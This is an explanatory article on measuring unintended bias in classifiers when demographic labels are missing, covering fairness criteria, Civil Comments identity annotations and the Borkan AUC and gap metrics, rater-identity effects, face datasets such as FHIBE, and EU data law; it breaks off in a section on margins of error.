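# Measuring classifier bias without demographic labels: identity annotations, challenge sets and the detection of dataset artifacts

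## What a bias measurement needs, and why demographic labels are missing

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as comments into toxic and harmless, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. It has unintended bias when it performs differently for different groups of people and the task does not call for the difference. For example, a toxicity filter is biased if it removes harmless posts by Black writers more often than harmless posts by white writers. To detect this, an evaluator has to know which writers are Black. A record of the group a person belongs to is called a demographic label, and organisations that run classifiers often do not have one. Researchers have built several substitutes, but judging them requires some understanding of how bias is measured when labels are available.

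### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a score for each example. A higher score means the example is more likely to belong to the category being detected (the "positive" category, here toxic comments). The operator picks a threshold and treats everything above it as positive.

Take five comments. Two are toxic, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6; three are harmless, with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags both toxic comments and one harmless one. Its false positive rate, the share of negative examples that it wrongly marks positive, is one in three. Its false negative rate, the share of positive examples that it misses, is zero. Raise the threshold to 0.8 and the harmless comment escapes, but so does the toxic comment that scored 0.6: the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate climbs to one half. (Some authors prefer the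 true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate.)

The AUC, short for area under the curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The five comments make six pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, and the toxic comment scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. A classifier can have a high AUC within a group and still treat that group badly. If a filter added 0.3 to the score of every comment by one group of writers, the ranking within the group and its AUC would stay the same, but the group's false positive rate at a shared threshold could rise sharply.

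### Three criteria and one table

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose two criteria of fair treatment as improvements on an older one, demographic parity. In a lending example, A is the applicant's group (0 or 1), D is the decision (1 if the lender grants the loan) and Y is the correct answer (1 if the applicant would repay).

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

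Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among the people who would repay:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds extends the requirement to the people who would default, so that true positive rates and false positive rates both match:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here are 200 invented applications.

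| Group | Would repay | Loans to these | Would default | Loans to these | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 2 (5%) | 50 of 100 |
| A = 1 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 of 100 |

The lender approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of a loan in one group and a 60% chance in the other, which violates equal opportunity. Equalized odds is violated by a wider margin, because the lender approves 5% of defaulters in one group and 40% in the other. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one of the groups. They also point out that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier.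 Here, a lender who made no mistakes would approve 60 people in the first row and 50 in the second.

Without the group labels, the two rows of the table merge into one, in which the lender approves 78 of the 110 people who would repay and 22 of the 90 who would default. That leaves no groups to compare, so none of the three criteria can be checked. With the group labels but without the correct answers, only the last column can be filled in, and by that column the lender looks fair. All three criteria therefore need group labels, and equal opportunity and equalized odds also need correct answers.

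In content moderation, people want the filter to leave their comments up. Equal opportunity therefore means that the filter is equally likely to remove harmless comments from each group, so we compare false positive rates across groups.

Deleting the group label from a classifier's inputs does not make it fair. Hardt and colleagues reject this "fairness through unawareness" because other features, alone or together, usually predict the deleted label. Deleting it only leaves the evaluator unable to check for bias. Even with complete data, a gap in outcomes between groups does not identify its cause. The fairness criteria depend only on the joint statistics of D, A and Y, and Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which people would intuitively judge differently, can produce identical statistics.

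### Whose identity

In work on text and images, "identity data" may describe the person who wrote the text or whom the system judges, the person mentioned in a text or shown in a picture, or the person who supplied the correct answer. Studies have found bias connected with each, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. The review also describes a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a popular toxicity scorer. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

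Bias can also depend on whom a comment mentions rather than who wrote it. A classifier may learn to treat the name of a religion or a sexual orientation as a sign of abuse. It would then flag a harmless remark about Islam whether a Muslim or a Christian posted it. Counting errors on comments that mention Muslims would reveal this bias, but not whether the classifier wrongly flags Muslim writers more often than others.

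Raters matter because they produce the Y in the formulas. Two online studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) analysed disagreement in toxicity datasets and found that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the polarisation in their labels.

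*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a dataset of posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Each post has six toxicity ratings, three from members of the group concerned and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members saw none, except in posts about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised. The same classifier can therefore have a different false positive rate depending on who rated the posts. Existing toxicity detectors averaged only 63.6% accuracy when members' ratings were treated as correct. The posts come from Toxigen, a collection of synthetic statements about minorities, so they have no human writers and cannot be used to measure bias against writers.

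*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that splitting raters into in-group and out-group misses disagreements among members of the same group.

### Self-reported and apparent identity

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between self-reported identity, which people state about themselves, and apparent identity, which an observer attributes to them. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), describe three ways of obtaining group labels: people classify themselves, raters ascribe a category to them from images or text, or a statistical model infers one. Self-report is probably the most accurate and also the sparsest. Ascription gives fuller but less accurate data, and it does not work for some characteristics; raters cannot determine sexual orientation from a photograph of a face, for example. Inference is common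 because it is cheap and scales well, but it has the greatest risk of error.

Apparent identity, though, is more than a poor copy of self-reported identity. Andrus and Villeneuve draw on a scheme that separates several dimensions of race, including the race people identify with, the race they select on a form, the race others see in them and the race they think others see. If discrimination depends on appearance, an audit that uses the race people selected on a form can miss it. An evaluator has to ask how the unfair treatment would arise before deciding which kind of identity to record.

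### The law on sensitive data

In Europe the main legal obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data. According to an annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these categories are race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Gender and age are not special categories.

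Missing demographic labels limit which biases companies measure. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance could see data on race, so most never tested for racial bias. One product manager told them that people ask "Where's race?" at every bias assessment.

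Until the summer of 2026, an exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allowed only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's class for sensitive uses such as hiring, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The regulation widened the exception because, according to its preamble, bias can arise from a deployer's actions or in tools outside the high-risk class, such as those that score applications for public permits. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's association.

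The exception still applies only when the processing is strictly necessary. The organisation must pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse, control and document access, and keep a record of why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access, which on its face makes outside audits difficult. It may use the exception only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot serve the same purpose effectively. The quality of these substitutes therefore matters legally, because a company that wants to process data on ethnicity has to explain why, for example, an artificial test set would not have been enough.

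The EU's two data protection bodies urged in January 2026 that the strict necessity standard should stay, the National Law Review reported. Mondaq's legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the negotiators' agreement reinstated it. The GDPR may change next. Under the tag *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that member states had agreed their position on a separate data omnibus in October 2026, and in mid-November it still described the GDPR changes as planned.

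The permission in Article 4a already applies, but the Act's duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training and test data for bias, do not begin until 2 December 2027 for one set of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in anything outside the high-risk class.

Finance practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that American lenders must collect demographic data on mortgage applicants but are nearly barred from doing so for other credit, even though anti-discrimination standards apply to both. One practitioner added that regulators do not enforce the ban on discrimination by sexuality because they know the data are hard to get.

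### Liability, cost and distrust

The law only partly explains why demographic labels are missing. Several of the people whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed said their companies feared that measuring a disparity without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a lawsuit. Others had to justify the expense by its effect on business targets, and dropped the work when they could not. A consultant wondered whether any platform would ever show millions of existing users a pop-up asking for their gender. Most of the interviewees worked in American for-profit technology companies, and the researchers recruited some of them through their own networks. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the reasons are, but weak evidence of how common each one is. They also predate Article 4a by more than five years.

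Users are suspicious of requests for demographic data. When one social media team asked people whether they would supply more of it to make search results more diverse, the reply was "then what are you not showing me?" Bogen (2024) writes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, that response rates to voluntary questions tend to be low. Some communities also decline or misreport more than others, often because earlier data collection harmed them. If the people a system treats badly are also the ones who skip the question, the measured gap can be misleading no matter how many others answer.

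### Whether to collect

One argument for collecting demographic data is that subtler discrimination stays hidden without it. Andrus and Villeneuve, who are not enthusiastic about collection, describe a cycle in which a company deploys a system, individuals report some egregious discrimination, and the company patches only what was reported. They give the example of COVID-19 in the United States, where most state and local data omitted patients' race, and the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities stayed largely obscure until the data improved. Bogen adds that too much deference to privacy can hinder efforts to fight discrimination.

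But demographic data can also hurt the people they describe. Governments can use them to find people to detain or deport. Organisations also use data in ways that nobody agreed to. The US Bureau of Prisons, for example, began using PATTERN, a tool built to assess the risk of reoffending, to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Users of the dating app Grindr largely stopped sharing their HIV status on it after learning that the company had passed the information to analytics firms. Andrus and Villeneuve also make the more basic objection that whoever draws up the categories decides which groups can appear in the results and, ultimately, what counts as unfair. A single category for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, for instance, hides the worse-off groups within it.

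The risk of misuse is a strong objection to keeping a permanent record of every user's ethnicity, but a much weaker one to a voluntary survey of a sample whose answers are held by a separate team. LinkedIn and YouTube have both run voluntary surveys. The objection about categories applies to surveys of any size and to every substitute that uses the same categories. Neither side holds an absolute position. Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collection, and Bogen advises practitioners to prefer, where possible, methods that avoid tying sensitive data to individuals. In her view, the lack of demographic data does not make testing impossible or excuse careless collection.

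### Dataset artifacts and the substitutes

An evaluator can look for some faults without knowing anyone's demographic group. A dataset artifact is a pattern that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is not part of what the label means. If most of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive, the word predicts toxicity in that dataset, and a classifier may learn to flag it anywhere. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* traces this finding about identity terms to work from 2018. Keyword searches make such patterns more likely, and 73 of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* relied on them at least partly. Many artifacts, however, have nothing to do with people. A classifier that associates exclamation marks with abuse has a defect, but finding that defect does not show whether it affects one group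 more than others.

The substitutes supply different parts of the table. Identity annotations, which raters add to say whom a text mentions or who a person in an image appears to be, fill the group column for real examples. Civil Comments, a large public collection of online comments, has them. Inference fills the same column with a guess from a proxy, an observed feature such as a surname or postcode that correlates with the group. People build challenge sets by writing or selecting examples to test one specific behaviour, so they set both the group mentioned and the correct answer themselves. They often do this by inserting different identity terms into a template, a sentence with an empty slot. Unsupervised methods don't use the group column. They search the data for artifacts, or a classifier's errors for slices, which are subsets that share some feature. A person must then work out whether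 the pattern corresponds to a real group, as auditors of a Dutch risk profile for student grants had to do.

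## How identity annotations are made and used

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, its operators left the public comments in an open archive for researchers. The comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The archive holds the text of each comment, the article it belonged to and when it was posted, but no user IDs. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that builds tools against online harassment, added labels for toxicity and identity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw made the labels and proposes metrics that use them.

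### From comments to labels

Crowd raters read each comment on its own, without the comment it replied to. For toxicity, they chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. For identity, they answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by selecting from a list:

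| Question about | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, homosexual (gay or lesbian), bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | Physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

(Borkan and colleagues leave Asian out of their printed list, but the released data and their own results include it.)

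Few news comments mention an identity, so Jigsaw trained models on data from earlier rounds of identity labelling and used them to preselect some of the comments for raters. This saved a lot of work, but the labelled comments are not a random sample. For example, the share that mention Muslims differs from the share on the news sites, and ways of referring to Muslims that the models failed to recognise are probably underrepresented.

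The result was 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, of which about 450,000 also have identity labels. The public release adds separate validation and test portions, which bring the number of comments with toxicity labels to almost exactly two million.

Each label in the release is the fraction of raters who applied it. If three out of ten raters thought a comment mentioned Muslims, its Muslim label is 0.3, and users must decide whether to count that as a mention. Under the common cut-off of 0.5 it doesn't count, and the comment is grouped with the background comments, those treated as not mentioning Muslims. Hugging Face's *jigsaw unintended bias* page shows that the release also gives the number of raters behind each comment's labels, so users can tell whether a label of 0.5 means one rater out of two or five out of ten.

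Researchers pay raters to label mentions of identity, instead of having a program search for words like "gay", because people often discuss a group without naming it. Borkan and colleagues give the examples of "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for "gay" or "atheist" would miss. Raters can also tell a black person from a black car. However, Borkan and colleagues did not measure how much the raters improved on word matching, and left that comparison to future work.

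The share of comments labeled toxic also varies with the group mentioned. Raters found 8% of all the comments toxic, but 13.7% of those that mention women, 21.3% of those that mention transgender people and 28.4% of those that mention gay men or lesbians. This imbalance encourages classifiers to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. It also complicates measurement, because a metric that depends on the share of toxic comments in a group would report differences unrelated to the classifier. An earlier metric from the same team had this flaw.

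### The metrics

The identity annotations split a test set into a subgroup, the comments that mention a given identity, and the background, all the others. The toxicity labels split each of these again. Here are invented scores for the four resulting sets:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.8, 0.3 |

Borkan and colleagues compute three AUCs, each from one toxic set and one non-toxic set.

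| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value means | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group | 4/4 = 1 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely | 4/6 = 0.67 |
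| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely | 4/4 = 1 |

The BPSN AUC is the share of pairs, each matching a toxic background comment with a harmless subgroup comment, in which the toxic comment scores higher. The toxic comment at 0.9 scores higher than both harmless ones. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than the harmless comment at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.8. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. To avoid flagging the harmless comment at 0.8, an operator would have to set the threshold above that score, and the filter would then miss two of the three toxic background comments.

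The Subgroup AUC of 1 hides this problem, because the classifier scores the whole subgroup too high without disturbing the ranking inside it.

Because an AUC is a share of pairs, it does not depend on how many toxic and harmless comments a group has. Borkan and colleagues checked this with simulated scores. When they shifted a subgroup's scores upwards, the BPSN AUC was 0.76. It was still 0.76 when they kept the same shift but gave the subgroup many more toxic comments.

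An AUC falls only when a shift is large enough to put some pairs in the wrong order. For smaller shifts there is the average equality gap (AEG), which compares like with like: toxic comments in the subgroup with toxic comments in the background, or harmless with harmless. The toxic version is called the Positive AEG and the harmless version the Negative AEG, whatever sign their values have. If S is the score of a random toxic subgroup comment and B that of a random toxic background comment, then

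Positive AEG = 1/2 − Pr(B > S)

A classifier that treats subgroup and background comments alike has an AEG of 0, because either comment is equally likely to score higher. The AEG ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. In the example, the background comment scores higher in only one of the six toxic pairs (0.9 against 0.85), so the Positive AEG is 1/2 − 1/6, or 0.33. No harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless subgroup comment, so the Negative AEG is 0.5, the maximum.

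Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area. Let x be the true positive rate of the subgroup and y that of the background at the same threshold. Plotting y against x for every threshold gives a curve, and

Positive AEG = ∫ (y − x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

Borkan and colleagues present the two definitions as equivalent, but the definitions have opposite signs. The area under the curve equals Pr(B > S) and the area under the diagonal is 1/2, so the integral is Pr(B > S) − 1/2, which is −0.33 in the example. (The signs agree if the limits 0 and 1 refer to the threshold instead, because x falls as the threshold rises.) Their reported results follow the probability formula, in which a positive gap means that the subgroup scores higher, so anyone who computes the gap from the integral could easily report the bias in the wrong direction.

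In one simulation, a small upward shift in the scores of comments about a group left all three AUCs at 0.99 or above, while both AEGs reached 0.42. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. An operator could still find a single threshold that works for all groups, but a site that sorts comments by score would show harmless comments about the group lower on the page.

The AEG is 0 if the subgroup's and the background's true positive rates match at every threshold, but an AEG of 0 guarantees only that they match at some threshold. Borkan and colleagues simulated a subgroup whose scores had the same centre as the background's but a much wider spread. None of the metrics showed bias, yet at a threshold away from the centre, the filter would catch a different share of toxic comments about the subgroup than of toxic background comments.

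With three AUCs and two gaps for each identity, the results soon fill a page, and a competition needs a single number. Jigsaw ran one on the data-science site Kaggle, which drew more than 3,000 teams. The scoring code in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning competitions for testing AI agents, uses nine of the identities. For each type of AUC, it combines the nine values m into a power mean with exponent −5:

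M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

The final score is the average of the three power means and the overall AUC. The negative exponent gives the most weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.6, the ordinary mean is 0.91 but the power mean is 0.83. A team therefore gains most by raising the lowest group's AUC. Oddly, the mlebench version rounds the classifier's scores to 0 or 1 before it computes the AUCs, which applies a threshold of 0.5 to metrics designed to work without one.

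### What the metrics found

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's public scoring service. The first version had a known problem with identity terms. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides, Vasserman shows that such a classifier gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. To fix the problem, Jigsaw added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to the 127,820 training examples, so that frequently attacked identities would no longer appear mostly in abuse. The later version included this fix.

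On Civil Comments, both versions tended towards false positives. Subgroup and BPSN AUCs were lower than BNSP AUCs. Negative AEGs were mostly above zero and Positive AEGs mostly below it, so harmless comments about a group tended to score higher than other harmless comments, and toxic comments about a group tended to score lower than other toxic comments. This brought the scores of harmless and toxic comments about a group closer together, which helps to explain the low Subgroup AUCs. Bias was strongest for comments that mention Black, gay or Jewish people and weakest for those that mention men, Christians or Asians. Overall, bias was greater on Civil Comments than on template sentences.

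The harmless examples that Jigsaw added to the training data helped mainly with the comment lengths and identities they covered. Most were short, because the imbalance in the training data was worst among short comments. On comments under 100 characters, the later version of the classifier did better for most identities, but the exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, little changed, so the choice of which comments to evaluate could have led to opposite conclusions about whether the remedy worked.

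*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they, too, frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also missed hate speech that avoided such terms, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat the original measurements. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in research, and documents how dependent researchers became on one proprietary tool. The labelled comments remain public, so evaluators can still apply the same metrics to other classifiers.

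### Mentions are not authors

Vasserman states explicitly that a comment's subgroup in Civil Comments depends on what the comment discusses, not on who wrote or received it. The dataset has no user IDs, so researchers also cannot link the comments to other information about their writers.

The bias that causes a low BPSN AUC for gay people probably harms gay writers more than others, since they are likely to write about being gay more often, but this can't be confirmed from Civil Comments. These metrics would also miss some bias against writers. For example, a filter that penalised African American English would harm the writers of comments about football and the weather as well as race, and most of those comments would be in the background set.

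The annotation does not record the role of the identity in the comment. An insult aimed at gay men and a gay man's account of his own wedding can carry the same identity label. Raters also did not see the earlier comment in the thread. If someone writes "they should all go home" in reply to a comment about Muslims, a rater who sees only the reply has no reason to tick "Muslim" and may not find the reply toxic.

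The list of identities offered to raters is not comprehensive, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the options to balance coverage against the raters' accuracy and the need for enough examples of each identity. Raters are not asked about age or nationality, so the annotations cannot be used to detect bias in comments about old people or Mexicans as such. Sikhs share "other religion" with every other faith that lacks an option, so a classifier could treat one of those faiths badly and another well without the average showing it.

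### Raters' own identities

All these metrics treat the toxicity labels as correct, which Borkan and colleagues call a significant assumption. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on who the raters are. Through a contractor, they recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans or Black people, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

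The average differences were small. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than LGBTQ raters' and not significantly different from African American raters'. Their odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 10% lower than LGBTQ raters' and 6% lower than African American raters'. But control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to call a comment an insult.

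A small average difference between pools can hide large disagreements in opposite directions. On about 12% of the comments, the African American pool's mean toxicity rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of the comments with gaps this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched. With only five raters per pool, some gaps of this size would also appear between two pools of the same kind, so 12% overstates the effect of the raters' identity. But chance alone does not obviously explain why the gaps are concentrated on comments about identity.

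Goyal and colleagues picked examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps between the rater pools. These are not typical, but they suggest what the pools were reacting to. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a suspect was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another wrote "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", which four of the five control raters found toxic and no LGBTQ rater did. But every LGBTQ rater and no control rater objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour.

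Such disagreements can change a bias measurement. In the earlier example with invented scores, if raters from the group concerned judge the subgroup comment that scored 0.85 to be harmless, the harmless subgroup scores become 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3. The toxic background comment at 0.9 scores higher than all three, while those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than only one, so the BPSN AUC drops from 0.67 to 5/9, or 0.56.

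Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had better BPSN AUCs than the control classifier for "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The one trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Raters from one marginalised group apparently can't replace raters from another. The ranking changed on the Civil Comments test set, where the African American pool's classifier had an AUC of 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. But that test set uses the original labels, so the LGBTQ pool's classifier may have lost points where its raters disagreed with those labels.

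Later work supports the finding that raters' identity matters. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, ethnicity mattered in all but one of the datasets, while the effect of age varied among them. *Who and What?* (2026) describes four newer collections that record who the raters are. One, by Kumar and colleagues, covers comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan and gives each rater's gender, age, ethnicity, politics, LGBTQ+ status and religiousness, among other traits. Another, D3CODE, adds country and moral outlook. With such data, an evaluator can compute the same bias metric separately for each group of raters and check whether the conclusion holds. The added information still describes the raters, not the people who wrote the comments.

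### Apparent identity in images

In photographs, the identity annotation usually describes the person the system is classifying. If a face detector misses a woman's face, for example, the error affects her directly. Image annotations therefore come closer to measuring bias against people than annotations of identity mentions in text do, but it matters whether the label came from an observer or from the person pictured.

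WIDER FACE, a standard collection of 32,203 images for testing face detectors, has no demographic labels. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had one annotator record the perceived sex of each face and its perceived ethnicity as Asian, Black, Indian or White. They chose ethnicity over skin tone partly because EU law refers to ethnic origin, and partly because lighting changes how skin looks. For example, Barack Obama appears to have different skin tones in two of their sample photographs.

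They first removed images with very small, blurred or hidden faces. They then discarded any image in which the annotator was unsure about a face or thought it fitted none of the four ethnic categories, as could happen with Native Americans. That left 16,256 images, about 71% of which showed White people. Discarding doubtful cases avoids forced guesses, but it also removes the people whose appearance is hardest to categorise, so a detector could fail on them without affecting the results.

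Moussi and colleagues checked the annotations by converting the clearest faces into numerical descriptions with a face recognition model. Faces with the same label mostly clustered together, and a simple classifier could usually predict a face's label from those of its neighbours. This is good evidence that the annotator was consistent, but it doesn't indicate whether the people in the photographs would describe themselves with the same labels.

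Moussi and colleagues then trained a face detector and compared recall, the share of faces it found, across four ethnic groups. Recall was lowest for Black faces. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of recall across the groups, which was 0.024. Next they retrained the detector several times, leaving one group out of the training data each time. When they left out Black faces, the disparity rose to 0.033. Recall was then 0.835 for Black faces and at least 0.900 for each of the other groups. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces made little difference.

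The same experiment with sex shows how a disparity can be misleading. The original detector found 76.0% of female faces and 73.0% of male ones. When Moussi and colleagues left female faces out of the training data, the disparity halved, from 0.015 to 0.007, because the detector became worse at finding female faces. Its recall for male faces barely changed.

### Self-reported identity in images

Sony AI chose the more expensive method of asking people to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photographs of themselves and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, as well as details such as hairstyle and pose. They consented to this use of their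 images and can withdraw them at any time and keep their payment.

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models for eight tasks on the images, from detecting faces to estimating poses. Models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern was far from uniform. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of European men. (The groups are defined by pronouns, "he/him/his" and "she/her/hers", together with ancestry and skin tone.)

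The additional details helped explain some gaps in performance. Face detectors did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she", and for RetinaFace one reason was baldness. Face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, did worse on people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more between photographs. A developer who knows this can make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

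They also helped to resolve a contradiction between two datasets. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset collected without its subjects' consent. For one of the models, Xiang and colleagues traced errors to how much of the body was visible, and among images with most of the body in view, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. Correct demographic labels alone would not have explained the contradiction, because a dataset can show a gap in accuracy that has little to do with skin tone if people in one group are more often photographed lying down or half hidden.

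Self-reports can also reveal errors that labels based on appearance would hide. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misidentified the gender of people with unexpected hairstyles, such as people with long hair who use "he". An annotator who judged gender by hair might have made the same mistake and marked the model correct.

Self-reported labels have weaknesses too. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) note in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony accepted participants' stated ages and pronouns because it could not verify them. Sony recruited only adults who could pass a short English test and excluded residents of mainland China and four American states, including California and Texas. It aimed for roughly equal numbers across 50 groups, but the dataset overrepresents young people and people of African and Asian ancestry. To protect privacy, Sony published only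 totals for disability status, so nobody can use the public data to check whether a model fails disabled people.

The photographs are also easier than many that a deployed system would process. People who photograph themselves for a dataset tend to be near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and Xiang and colleagues think this is probably one reason why many models did better on FHIBE than on images scraped from the web. A small gap in performance between groups on FHIBE could therefore be larger in deployment.

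Consent and self-report are expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, or about $30 per image kept. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost around $450,000 more, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at least part-time. Even then, dividing the images by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, too few to measure most groups with any precision.

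## Why small annotated groups leave bias uncertain

Only a small share of Civil Comments mentions any one group. Borkan and colleagues report 1,291 comments that mention heterosexual people and 2,499 that mention transgender people. To test whether a filter misses a larger share of the toxic comments about one of these groups, an evaluator would compare false negative rates, which count only toxic comments. Raters found 22.77% of the comments about heterosexual people toxic and 21.29% of those about transgender people, which leaves about 294 comments to compare with about 532.

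### The margin of error of a gap

Treat the comments as a random sample of those the filter might meet, and let p be the filter's true false negative rate for a group. Each toxic comment counts as 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter catches it. The variance of this number is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n comments is p(1 − p)/n. If the two groups' samples are independent, their variances add up. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is therefore

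SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

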